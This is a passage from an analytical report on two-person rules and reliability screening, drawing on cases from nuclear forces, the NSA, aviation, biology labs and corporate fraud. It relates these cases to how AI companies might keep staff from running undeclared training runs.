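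Newer figures would also be hard to compare with the old ones. The Air Force had the largest share of certified people in the 1980s, and its guards now have a separate program. A fall in the PRP total could mean only that the Air Force counts its guards elsewhere.

### The cases that removals do not count

Removal statistics include only people whose problems someone noticed. Abrams describes several people whose problems were noticed too late at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where about 1,000 people were certified. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself while on duty in a guard tower. For weeks he had talked about suicide and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. According to GAO, fellow servicemen told investigators they had not reported this because he was always joking.

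A year later, according to the official account, a technician who worked on a submarine's missile fire-control system killed three people and then himself. A lawyer for his family disputed this and argued that he had been murdered too. The Navy found that his peers knew he drank heavily, carried an unauthorized handgun and talked about having no problem killing anyone. Nobody had reported this to the supervisors responsible for his certification.

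Better reporting might have led to the removal of both men. It is less clear what would have identified another Bangor fire-control technician, who murdered an elderly couple in July 1989. According to Abrams, a Navy review of the technician's records reportedly found no problems with the screening. Three cases from one base cannot establish how often screening fails, but they show that certified people can be dangerous, sometimes after colleagues have seen warning signs and sometimes with none in their records.

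A senior Pentagon official told GAO that reports from peers had rarely alerted supervisors to potential problems. The rules at the time did not require such reports. GAO welcomed a draft rule that would require them, and the current rules do. The effect of this change is difficult to judge because the Pentagon's yearly form records why people lost certification but not how the problem was discovered.

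GAO also found that certifying officials had not recorded why they accepted some candidates who had used drugs before military service. This was true of 6 of the 54 personnel files its staff read at one of the four sites they visited. One man had told interviewers he had used marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school. Without a recorded reason, a later reviewer could not tell whether the officials had made a careful exception or overlooked the drug use.

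None of the Bangor cases involved an attempt to misuse a nuclear weapon. John Walker, a Navy petty officer in the PRP, was much closer to the insider that two-person control is meant to stop. He led a ring that sold classified documents to the Soviet Union from 1968 onward. Abrams uses the case to show that the program could neither predict nor detect such a betrayal. Someone in a mental health crisis may show it openly, but Walker had a strong reason to appear reliable.

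Commanders may also keep people whom they know to be unsuitable. In 1969 an Air Force major admitted that he had let three men he knew had psychiatric problems continue guarding nuclear weapons because he was short of staff. The certifying official still has to weigh reliability against the need to fill a shift. At an AI company in a hurry to start training, the manager responsible for the schedule would face a similar temptation if they also decided who was fit to approve the run.

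In 1986 Abrams could find no independent evaluation of the program's effectiveness and could not tell whether the military had ever done one. Abrams proposed that a doctor examine every candidate, that an interviewer assess emotional stability, and that everyone take a standard psychological test. Under the current manual, doctors still examine candidates only when the records are inadequate, and psychological testing is not routine. Abrams also warned that reviewers might miss mental health records because clinics kept them separately. That risk seems smaller now, because the current definition of health records expressly includes them.

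An evaluation would be difficult in any case. To calculate the share of dangerous people the program misses, researchers would need to know how many certified people were dangerous, including those nobody caught.

### Why screening struggles with rare betrayals

Screening can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. In an invented example, 10 of 10,000 people would betray the trust placed in them, and a screen correctly flags 80% of those 10 but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 8 of the 10 and about 500 other people. Nobody has measured the corresponding rates for the PRP.

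The screen would sort the 10,000 people roughly as follows:

| | Would betray the trust | Would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 500 | 508 |
| Cleared | 2 | 9,490 | 9,492 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 8 of the 508 flagged people, or about 1.6%, would be dishonest. The screen is unlikely to flag any given honest person, but there are 999 honest people for each dishonest one, so false alarms greatly outnumber correct flags.

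The screen would still be useful. If the employer removed everyone it flagged, the share of people who would betray the trust would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,700. But the employer would lose 500 trustworthy people and still employ two untrustworthy ones. If the screen flagged only 0.5% of the trustworthy people and still caught eight of the ten untrustworthy ones, about 14% of the flags would be correct. In practice, an employer who demands stronger evidence before flagging someone usually misses more untrustworthy people.

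Screening works better for common problems. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the 10,000 people use drugs and that the screen is as accurate as before. It would flag 800 users and 450 people who do not use drugs, so 64% of the flags would be correct. A urine test also detects drug use directly, while a certifying official has to infer disloyalty from signs such as debt, which many loyal people also have. The PRP's record of finding drug users is therefore weak evidence of its ability to find a future spy.

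A loyal technician who is drunk or negligent around a warhead is still dangerous, so the roughly 4% of people removed each year should not be counted as false alarms, even if almost none of them would have betrayed the country. An AI company would have less reason to accept so many removals if its only aim were to find people who might help conceal a training run.

AI companies would also screen far fewer people. If 100 compliance officers went through the invented screen, it would wrongly flag about five of them, and there would be about a 10% chance that the group included anyone who would betray the trust. These figures hold only if the officers resemble the original 10,000 people. That might be a reasonable assumption for an officer whom a lone employee happened to approach, but a company's leadership could choose an officer it expected to be compliant, and a state could threaten one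 who had passed every check.

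## Investigations of lapses in nuclear forces

After a lapse in a nuclear unit, investigators can interview the crews, read the logs and sometimes search the crews' phones. Their findings show how the two-person rule and reliability screening work in practice, in much more detail than yearly totals can. No lapse on the public record led to an unauthorized American launch or nuclear detonation, but in most of them several people who had a duty to check one another let the same mistake or offense pass.

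### American weapons on allied aircraft, 1960

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibited foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. In 1958, when Congress allowed closer nuclear cooperation with allies, defense officials assured it that American forces would keep the nuclear parts of the weapons separate from the aircraft and missiles that would carry them.

Two years later the military abandoned that separation. In January 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander, decided to put allied strike aircraft on alert with complete American weapons attached, and the procedure took effect in July. In squadrons that Norstad considered capable, two aircraft stood ready to leave within 15 minutes. An American custodian had to keep control of each weapon until Norstad released it.

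The Defense Department did not tell Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in advance, although the law required it to keep the committee fully informed. Late in 1960 a group from the committee inspected 15 nuclear weapon sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey, according to an appraisal by the State Department's Office of Special Assistant to the Secretary for Atomic Energy Matters (1961). Chet Holifield, the congressman who led the group, later told a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that the United States had held custody in a technical sense but very little real custody, and that for all practical purposes friendly nations had the weapons.

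Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who traveled with the group, described one airbase years later in a documentary released by the National Security Archive. A young American soldier there was guarding German fighter-bombers that carried nuclear weapons. Agnew asked what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off without authorization. The soldier was unsure, and Agnew advised him to shoot at the weapons to disable them.

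With two nations present at that airbase, neither was supposed to be able to use the weapons alone. But the soldier seems to have had no clear instructions for the event he was there to prevent, and the weapons did not yet have coded locks.

The Defense Department's standard was that nobody should be able to get at a weapon without using force. It went further with some systems, such as Nike Hercules air-defense missiles, whose American custodians kept the motor igniters and the plug that armed the warhead, and controlled the firing console. The department argued that removing a vital part from Thor and Jupiter missiles would delay a launch too much, and relied instead on its agreement with the ally and on the custodian's control of the launch.

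Officials disagreed about whether these arrangements broke the law. The State and Defense Departments maintained that American custody continued throughout. Holifield had conceded in February 1960 that guarding a weapon on a parked aircraft was almost as good as guarding one in a bunker, but he thought custody ended at takeoff. Senator Clinton Anderson believed custody became joint as soon as the weapon was loaded. More important here, the inspectors found that in practice the second party often could not have stopped the first.

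The group recommended permissive action links for all American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. If only Americans held the code, allied pilots could take off with a bomb but not detonate it. Holifield said the group wanted protection against espionage, sabotage and "a Colonel's Revolt." According to *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), President Kennedy had decided by May 1962 to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces. His memorandum on permissive action links followed in June.

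In September 1962, Holifield told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a new inspection had found great improvement. The military was also paying more attention to the emotional stability and background of American custodians. Senator Wallace Bennett, who had been on the 1960 trip, still worried that local pressure could gradually weaken the arrangement until it existed mainly on paper.

Holifield and General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that weapons entirely in American hands needed the locks. Lemnitzer feared that an attack on a headquarters could leave American forces with weapons they could not unlock.

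A compliance officer who could object to a training run but not stop the chips from starting would be in much the same position as the soldier Agnew met.

### Six warheads that nobody noticed, 2007

On August 30, 2007, the pilots of a B-52 bomber flew more than 1,400 miles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana without knowing that the plane had six nuclear warheads under one wing.

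The Air Force was moving cruise missiles between the two bases after removing their warheads. Each pylon, a mount that attaches under the bomber's wing, carried six missiles. Staff at Minot had planned to send two particular pylons, then replaced one of them with a pylon whose missiles contained parts closer to their expiration dates. They updated the movement plan but not the crews' daily work documents, which still listed the original pylon, whose missiles still had their warheads.

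A cruise missile with a warhead looks the same from the outside as one without. The procedure therefore required four groups in turn to check what was inside, as the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains. The board is a panel of outside advisers to the defense secretary. Witnesses and senators went through the failures again in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a hearing on the incident. Together, the two documents give this sequence:

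| Who | What they had to do | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout crew, which opens the storage building | Verify every weapon inside before any other work began | Did not verify them properly |
| Munitions scheduling office | Verify the pylon's status before letting it move | Gave permission without verifying it |
| Convoy crew, which tows the pylon | Verify the payload, then connect the trailer | Connected the trailer while the first check was still under way and skipped their own |
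| Crew chief at the aircraft | Verify the payload before accepting it | Accepted it without verifying it |
| Aircrew | Check every missile on both pylons | Did not check them all |
| Aircraft commander | Confirm the crew's check and record it in the log | Did neither |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* reports that the officer who inspected the missiles for the aircrew looked at only one pylon, which happened to be the one without warheads.

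A deputy maintenance chief noticed that the pylon did not have the expected number, but did not tell a supervisor or ask anyone to check the payload.

The loaded bomber stood at Minot without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require because everyone believed the missiles were harmless. Nobody would have had a reason to treat the area around it as a no-lone zone either, since the two-person concept can protect a weapon only if people know it is there.

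At Barksdale, the bomber sat on the ramp for nine hours before a convoy crew came to unload it. The crew followed the procedure, checked the payload and found the warheads. By then, the Air Force had gone more than 36 hours without knowing where they were.

Major General Douglas Raaberg, who led the first inquiry, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that about 25 people had failed to do something required of them. A careless individual or a badly matched pair is unlikely to explain so many failures. The Defense Science Board found that crews at B-52 bases had developed shortcuts over the years, and that nobody above the wing, the main unit at a base, had properly reviewed them.

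The first check in the storage building should have taken about 45 minutes, but crews saved time by starting the next job before the check was finished. Missiles without warheads had to be clearly marked. Crews had once put placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it, but no written directive specified the method, and by 2007 crews at Minot were using a single sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon. Some crew members did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload required them to look at it.

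The Air Force had also stopped requiring each crew that handed over a bomber weapon to check its serial number and sign for it. It dropped the requirement because bomber weapons normally left storage only for exercises on the base, but kept it for missile warheads, which regularly leave the base by road. Signing would have required someone to compare a number on paper with a number on the missile, though it would not have guaranteed an honest check.

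Each crew could assume that another had already looked or soon would. The political scientist Scott Sagan has described this weakness of layered checks. The checks were also open to a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards, because all the crews believed that the day's work involved no warheads. A compliance officer who relied on a developer's own schedule to approve training runs could make the same mistake with a job that the schedule described as routine.

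The investigators disagreed about how far the problem extended. The Air Force blamed a breakdown of leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen at the two bases, along with declining attention to the nuclear mission. The board found causes that went back more than a decade and extended across the Defense Department. Senator John Warner said it was hard to reconcile an isolated incident with a long decline in discipline. The board had better evidence on this point, because its members had spoken to other crews and found that many were also confused about the procedures.

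Inspectors had missed the shortcuts. Their readiness inspections sometimes required a wing to prepare only one aircraft. General Larry Welch, who led the board's investigation, told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*.

The Air Force temporarily decertified 90 people, several times as many as Raaberg held at fault, and restored those who were not involved. It removed seven leaders, including a wing commander, and took action against 13 people under military law. It also added to its instructions to address specific gaps. The board advised the Air Force to bring back signed handovers with serial numbers, to require the wing commander's approval before any nuclear-capable cruise missile left the storage area, and to store missiles without warheads in separate buildings. By February 2008, the three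 inquiries into the incident had produced 132 recommendations, and the Air Force had carried out nearly a quarter of them.

### Misdirected fuzes, open doors and a disputed code

A month after that hearing, the Pentagon disclosed another mistake. In 2006 the military supply system had sent Taiwan four nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman missiles, containing the fuzes for nuclear warheads, instead of the helicopter batteries Taiwan had ordered. The assemblies contained no nuclear material. They had been in a warehouse at Hill Air Force Base in Utah, where staff had to take inventory every three months. But American officials did not realize what was missing until early 2008, after Taiwan had reported that the delivery was wrong.

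Defense Secretary Robert Gates had an admiral investigate, and in June 2008 the Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff resigned at Gates's request. According to World Politics Review's *Defense Panel Raises Nuclear Alarm*, Gates also set up a task force that month under former defense secretary James Schlesinger to examine how the Pentagon managed nuclear weapons. *Independent Assessment of the Air Force Nuclear Enterprise* (Welch, Gold and colleagues) groups the shipment with the Minot flight as incidents that needed urgent correction. In both cases, the people handling the hardware relied on records that did not match it.

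Two lapses in 2013 took place inside launch centers, where the two-person rule is strictest. One officer may sleep during a shift, but only if the blast door is secured. The Associated Press reported in October 2013 that the Air Force had punished two crews that year, one at Minot and one at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, for leaving the door open while one officer slept. The other officer in the room was best placed to report such a breach but was also taking part in it. Launch officers told the AP that other crews had done the same many times without getting caught.

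Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a prominent critic of nuclear policy, said that Strategic Air Command, which then ran the missile force, had set the missiles' unlock codes to eight zeros because it feared that crews might not receive the real codes in a war. He said that crews had to confirm this setting as part of their launch checklists until 1977. He also said that one officer acting alone could have defeated the two-key control in the launch centers of that period.

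The Air Force told a House committee that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile. This does not quite answer Blair, who described how the codes were set and did not allege that anyone had enabled a missile with them. The matter remains disputed. If Blair was right, the command itself had disabled a safeguard and crews followed instructions in leaving it disabled, so even careful and honest crews would not have corrected the problem.

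### Shared exam answers at Malmstrom, 2011–2013

At Malmstrom, certified officers knowingly helped one another break a rule. Launch officers took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions, and needed 90% to pass. The Air Force relied on these tests to show that each crew member knew the job well enough to recognize a partner's mistake.

Investigators discovered the cheating by accident when they searched officers' phones during an inquiry into synthetic drugs and found test material, according to *A year later* (Lowther, 2015), an account by a member of a team that investigated morale in the missile force. In the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson said that four officers were at the center of the ring and had shared answers by text message and photograph. One photograph showed a classified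 answer. The messages suggested that the cheating could have begun as early as November 2011 and continued until November 2013.

A general reviewed 88 cases and found enough evidence in 79 of them. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the breakdown:

| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Received test material | 30 |
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
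| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for answers but did not get them | 3 |
| Total | 79 |

Malmstrom had roughly 190 launch officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cheating at Malmstrom* (2014), so about 42% of them took part in the cheating or kept quiet about it. Criminal investigators kept nine more cases, eight of them about the mishandling of classified information.

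All these officers were in the PRP and so had a duty to report one another. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that things could have been very different if a single person had spoken up.

The officers had strong reasons to stay silent about the cheating. Wilson said that none of them had needed the answers to pass, but commanders wanted perfect scores, and James had found that scores sometimes decided who was promoted. Officers believed that any error could end their careers. Some apparently saw sharing answers as helping a friend. The investigators concluded that leaders had pressed young officers for high scores "while tacitly condoning" rule-bending, according to a report in the Observer-Reporter, so a junior officer could reasonably have doubted that the chain of command wanted to hear about the cheating.

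No commander had taken part in the cheating, but the Air Force removed nine officers from leadership positions for poor oversight, and the wing commander resigned. PBS reported that no generals were punished. The investigation also left Malmstrom short of people. Officers who were still certified went from eight 24-hour shifts a month to ten, according to the U.S. Air Force, and crews from elsewhere helped fill the gaps. Discovering that many of its people are unreliable can therefore put a unit under severe strain, and its commanders may be tempted not to look too closely.

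Wilson said the evidence did not lead to any other base, but the search elsewhere was much weaker. Investigators held discussion groups with officers at the other missile bases, and the Air Force asked every crew member in the force whether they knew of compromised tests. Nobody outside Malmstrom said they did. At Malmstrom, nobody had reported the cheating for up to two years despite a duty to do so, and investigators uncovered it only by searching phones. The lack of reports from other bases is therefore weak evidence that nobody there cheated.

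Wilson also argued that the cheating would probably never have happened without the four officers at its center, three of whom were under investigation for drug offenses. Better screening might have removed those three. But the cheating also depended on dozens of colleagues who accepted the answers and said nothing, and most of them were not suspected of using drugs.

Afterwards, the Air Force stopped recording scores and graded the tests only as pass or fail. It planned to judge crews more by how they worked in the field, over a 17-month cycle like the one aircrews follow, and to let crew commanders make more decisions themselves.

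The 42% figure is weak evidence of how many of these officers would have helped with an unauthorized launch. Sharing an answer was easy, seemed harmless and benefited both people. An unauthorized launch would be an enormous crime, and most people would surely be far more willing to report a plan for one than to report cheating. Malmstrom is better evidence of how colleagues behave when an offense looks minor and everyone's career depends on the same results. If staff at an AI company regarded an undeclared training run as a paperwork problem, they would be more like the officers who shared answers.

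### Other cases among screened people

In 2013, Minot's missile wing passed an inspection overall, but inspectors gave its crews the equivalent of a D for skill in launch operations. The Associated Press reported that commanders then took 17 launch officers off duty for retraining, and that the deputy commander of their group had complained in an email of "rot" among the crews. Another officer, not among the 17, was under investigation for a possible compromise of launch codes. Commanders acted before anything worse happened, but the 17 had already been standing shifts with the launch keys.

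F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming had a drug ring among the airmen who guarded its missiles. The Associated Press reconstructed the case in 2018 from Air Force records. Airmen had bought, sold and used LSD in 2015 and 2016, and some had used other drugs. The Air Force disciplined 14 of them, and courts-martial convicted six of using or distributing LSD. Nobody accused them of taking drugs on duty.

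Investigators discovered the LSD ring in March 2016 because one of its members was careless on social media. The military's standard urine test would not have exposed the LSD use, since the Pentagon had dropped the drug from the test in 2006. The airmen knew about each other's offenses, which gave each a reason not to report the others.

In February 2023, after a nuclear safety inspection at Minot, the Air Force removed two commanders and four of their subordinates, citing a loss of confidence in them. Defense officials told the Associated Press that the base had failed the inspection. The Air Force did not accuse any of the six of misusing a weapon.

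### How reviewers came to see inspections and the PRP

After the cheating at Malmstrom, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces, one by Pentagon staff and one by outsiders. General Welch and retired Admiral John Harvey led the outside review. Hagel published the results in November 2014.

The reviewers found that the PRP had become a bureaucratic burden and that people spent too much effort keeping medical and administrative records free of errors an inspector might find. They wanted commanders to go back to judging reliability from their own knowledge of the people they led, and did not ask for stricter screening. Two months later, the Pentagon issued its current PRP manual, which emphasizes the whole person.

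Complete records would not have exposed the cheating at Malmstrom, where the warning signs were on private phones. A commander who knew the crews well might have heard about it, but a commander's judgment can fail too. The nine leaders whom the Air Force removed at Malmstrom were directly responsible for the crews and, according to Wilson, did not know what was going on.

Expert opinion on inspections changed even more. In 2008, Welch's panel thought inspections tested too little. Three years later, according to Kristensen's *Defense Science Board*, the same panel found progress as well as serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. By 2014, Wilson was blaming constant inspections and tests for a fear of failure that stopped airmen from admitting weaknesses.

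The Air Force's response to one kind of lapse may therefore have contributed to another. After Minot, it inspected crews more often and tolerated fewer errors. This should reduce inattention, but it made cheating more attractive to people who were already afraid of making mistakes. The timing fits this explanation, but the investigators at Malmstrom did not test it, and the demand for perfect scores may have begun before 2007.

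### What kinds of failure these were

The cases fall roughly into three groups, although some belong in more than one. The 1960 arrangement in Europe fits none of them well, because the second person was too weak to prevent anything.

| Case | Main kind of failure | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Minot to Barksdale, 2007 | Inattention, made worse by shared shortcuts | The next crew followed the procedure |
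| Fuzes sent to Taiwan, 2006 | Inattention | The recipient reported the wrong delivery |
| Open blast doors, 2013 | Shared shortcut | The Air Force caught two crews |
| Malmstrom exams, 2011–2013 | Deliberate collusion | Investigators searched phones for another reason |
| F.E. Warren drugs, 2015–2016 | Deliberate collusion | A member was careless on social media |

A second person helps most against inattention, provided that this person looks. The crew at Barksdale found the warheads in a routine check because it did not share the habits that had developed at Minot. A partner from the same unit is less useful against shortcuts that both people have learned and that save them both time. A partner is also less useful against collusion, because the partner may be taking part in it.

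None of the public accounts of the last three cases credits a colleague with raising the alarm. The threat of being reported seems to have done little to deter people who were breaking rules together, at least when the offense did not involve a weapon.

These cases do not show how often the two-person rule fails, because investigators examined them only after something had gone wrong. Nobody writes a report when a crew checks a pylon and finds nothing unusual. In 2013 the force had 450 missiles and one launch center for every ten, so crews worked about 16,400 shifts of 24 hours that year. The two crews punished for leaving blast doors open would amount to one violation in 8,200 shifts. If launch officers were right that crews often left the door open without getting caught, the true rate was higher, possibly much higher, but no one has measured it.

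The absence of any known unauthorized launch or detonation is also weak evidence that the rule works. The strength of that evidence depends on how many people seriously tried. If five people had tried independently and all had failed, the chance of success per attempt could still have been as high as 45%, because five failures in a row would then happen about 5% of the time. After 100 failed attempts, the same reasoning would put the upper limit at about 3%.

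Nobody has published a count of such attempts, and the true number may be zero. Any insider would also have faced coded locks, other launch crews and armed guards, so the two-person rule could be only part of the reason any attempt failed. If nobody ever tried, the clean record is not evidence that the rule would have stopped an attempt, though the rule may be one reason nobody tried.

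## Records from aircraft, code rooms, laboratories and banks

Other fields that use a second person are less secretive than nuclear forces, but none seems to have measured how often the control fails per attempt. Their records are more useful for learning how easily insiders find partners, how fully organizations follow the rule, and what it costs them.

### Code rooms after John Walker

An encryption machine scrambles messages using a secret setting called a key, and anyone with the same kind of machine and the same key can read them. John Walker, the Navy spy who was in the PRP, sold such keys. Station HYPO, a website about Navy codebreaking, reports that he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in late 1967 and offered secret documents. In January 1968 he left keys for the KW-7 encryption machine at a hiding place in the Virginia countryside. According to the CIA's *Ultra and the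 Walker Case*, he kept selling code material until he retired from the Navy in 1976. USNI News (2014) reports that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger believed the spying had given Moscow access to weapons and sensor data and naval tactics.

The spying continued after Walker retired because he had recruited others. His friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy communications specialist, also had access to code material. The other two members were Walker's brother Arthur and son Michael. The ring lasted 17 years, until Walker's ex-wife alerted the FBI.

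The Walker case suggests that an insider who looks for a partner may not be reported. Walker found three partners, and the tip that ended the ring came from outside it. But he chose them from his family and close friends. Under two-person control, he would have had to recruit whichever colleague was on duty, which would probably have been harder and riskier.

The armed forces now protect sensitive keys with two-person integrity. Two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles the keys. The keys' container has two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. The public evidence that Walker's arrest prompted this rule is thin. A Navy veteran who commented on a blog post by Schneier (2005), a security expert, recalled that the rule came after the arrest and became a "scheduling nightmare." The Navy had divided everyone into two groups, presumably so that each group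 knew one combination, and every shift needed someone from both.

Walker could copy a cryptographic key and leave the original in place, so a later inventory would have found nothing missing. The second person therefore has to notice the copying as it happens. A covert training run would leave more evidence, because it would occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months.

### The NSA after Edward Snowden

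Between August 2012 and May 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents from National Security Agency (NSA) systems, according to a 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general. After some of the documents became public in June 2013, the NSA began a security campaign that eventually comprised 40 measures, including two-person access to data centers and machine rooms.

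The NSA's director wanted every measure in place by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress's intelligence committees that it had completed 34 of them. The auditors then examined seven measures that they considered especially important, visiting four sites. They reached these conclusions:

| Measure | Auditors' conclusion |
|---|---|
| Define levels of access for system administrators | Effective |
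| Count the system administrators | Effective |
| Require two-person access to data centers and machine rooms | Partly in place |
| Require a second stage of authentication for administrators | Partly in place |
| Monitor what users with special privileges do | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of those users | Not effective |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not effective |

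The NSA used a consistent process to decide who could enter the rooms, but at three of the four sites the auditors found unlocked server racks and other unsecured equipment inside. The agency also had no guidance on managing the keys. If two people entered together and then separated, either might have been able to reach a machine unobserved. The public version of the audit omits many details, so it is unclear how closely partners stayed together. The auditors did not choose the sites at random, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of all NSA sites had the same problem.

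Before its campaign to reduce the number of users with special privileges, the NSA did not know how many such users it had. It made some of them reapply, and the number with privileges then rose steadily, but the agency reported the reduction as complete. A senior NSA technology official told the auditors that the agency had cared more about taking action than about assessing specific risks. The NSA replied that it had needed to act urgently, and called its progress a good news story.

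More than eight years after Snowden's disclosures, Burgess (2022) reported in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* that the NSA's own inspector general had found two-person controls improperly implemented in data centers and equipment rooms. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) lists unresolved recommendations only by date and number, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency has since fixed the problem.

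The NSA had money, a direct order from its director and a recent disaster to motivate it. Without outside inspections, an AI developer that announced a two-person rule might do no better. A rule that covered only rooms would also miss much of what matters at a developer, because an engineer can start a training run from a desk.

Software can apply two-person control to commands. Pedersen describes software by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh that requires two administrators to make the same change separately, on copies of a computer system. If the changes differ, the software discards them. The researchers asked test users to plant a back door, a hidden way into the system. Each user chose a different one, so the software detected them all. Two administrators who agreed on a back door beforehand would still be able to install it.

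### A second person in the cockpit

In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, deliberately crashed the plane in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. When the captain went to the toilet, Lubitz was left alone in the cockpit. He began a descent from 38,000 feet and refused to let the captain back in. The captain had an emergency code for the door, but a switch in the cockpit let Lubitz block it for five minutes. The lock was meant to keep hijackers out, and airlines had strengthened cockpit doors for the same reason after the hijackings of September 11, 2001.

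Two pilots can watch each other for most of a flight, but not when one of them leaves the cockpit. The simplest remedy is for a flight attendant to take the absent pilot's place. The attendant could not land the aircraft but could open the door to let the pilot back in.

According to Pedersen, every American airline already kept two people in the cockpit, although the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not require it. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, did not follow this practice. Within days of the crash, Canada ordered its airlines to do so, and the FAA made it compulsory. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) only recommended it.

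Many European pilots objected. The European Cockpit Association, which represents 38,000 of them, argued that the rule would bring people into the cockpit who could not fly and might have passed less thorough background checks. A malicious crew member would know that they would probably get a chance to enter the cockpit. EASA then surveyed people in the industry, and 86% of those who replied were pilots. Many of them said that the rule "introduces more risks than it mitigates." In late 2016 EASA proposed letting each airline decide whether to keep the rule. It also proposed psychological assessments for pilots before they began flying for an airline.

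The United States requires two people in the cockpit at all times, while Europe leaves the choice to airlines. Germanwings and other German airlines dropped the practice in 2017.

EASA's survey measured opinion, mostly among pilots, whom the rule treats as a possible threat. Pilots know cockpits well, but they may also resent the implied distrust, and the survey could not establish which risk was greater. Accident records are little help because deliberate crashes by pilots are rare. Pedersen mentions at least eight before Germanwings. If they happened about once every five years, there would be a 14% chance of a decade without one even if no airline changed anything.

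A two-person rule can also fail if the more senior person orders the other to leave. This may have happened on EgyptAir Flight 990, which crashed in 1999. In Pedersen's account, Gamil el-Batouty entered the cockpit after a senior pilot had left, ordered a younger first officer out, and put the plane into a dive. Egyptian authorities instead blamed a mechanical failure. A compliance officer who was junior to the executive planning a covert run could face the same pressure to obey.

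Screening had not identified Lubitz as a danger, and Lufthansa's records listed him as "100 percent fit" to fly. Psychological assessment might catch some pilots in his condition, but an assessment done before a pilot's career begins cannot detect an illness that develops later.

### Anthrax and the resistance of biologists

In 2001 someone mailed anthrax to two US senators and several news organizations, killing five people and injuring 17. The FBI came to suspect Bruce Ivins, who studied anthrax at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in 2008, before any trial.

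Pedersen writes that Ivins had passed a reliability program, which gave him the clearance and access he needed, and that he got around the laboratory's two-person controls. The claim about two-person controls is uncertain. Pedersen found documents suggesting that Fort Detrick had them while Ivins worked there, but did not find out how strict they were. Ivins worked there for decades, so the documents do not show that he needed a partner in 2001. If the FBI was right about him, the case is stronger evidence against screening than against two-person control.

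Researchers who work with dangerous organisms in the United States undergo a federal security risk assessment. The FBI checks their fingerprints against criminal and terrorist databases, and a person can fail because of a criminal history, mental illness or drug use. As of 2009, approval lasted five years. The assessment can find only what somebody has already documented, and it is much lighter than the PRP, which requires supervisors to keep observing people after certification.

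After Ivins died, expert panels considered whether biology should adopt safeguards like those of the nuclear forces. In reports in 2009 and 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, favored checking researchers' criminal, financial, employment, medical and drug histories, but did not recommend a mandatory national program modeled on the PRP. It also declined to recommend a federal two-person rule, partly because scientists did not support one, and left the decision to each laboratory.

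In 2009 a Defense Science Board task force judged that a two-person rule could help against insiders in military laboratories. But it called the rule "onerous" and costly, and said it would endanger the second person by exposing them to the same organisms. It thought that treating everyone as a suspect would hurt morale, and that video monitoring could detect and deter misconduct better. Army researchers added that many laboratories were too small for two people to work in comfortably.

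Stricter screening can also make staff harder to retain. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory that also does biological research, requires security clearances and yearly psychological evaluations for this work. The manager in charge of dangerous organisms there said that talented recruits "suffer a rude shock," which makes them hard to keep. AI developers compete intensely for a small number of researchers, so they would have similar reasons to resist stricter screening.

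A Canadian case shows why laboratories need to keep track of their material. In January 2009 Konan Michael Yao left a job at the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg with 22 vials from his Ebola research. The laboratory had considered him trustworthy and had not counted the vials, so managers did not notice they were missing for almost four months, until American border officers found them in his car. Yao said he wanted to continue his research at a new job in the United States.

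Warheads are easier to inventory than microbes because each is a single large object. A biologist can grow a new culture from a tiny sample, so even a careful inventory may miss a theft. Chips are also easier to count than microbes, but counting them would not reveal what they were computing.

### How often fraudsters have partners

Businesses have far more cases of collusion than nuclear forces do, and investigators have described thousands of them. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. ACFE, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, asked its certified members about frauds that people committed against their own employers. The results by number of perpetrators were:

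| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Range of the middle half of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000–$250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000–$580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000–$1,600,000 |

Nearly half the frauds involved collusion, as did 54% of those in the technology industry. About 63% of the collusive frauds involved at least three people, so having to recruit a third person evidently did not stop these groups.

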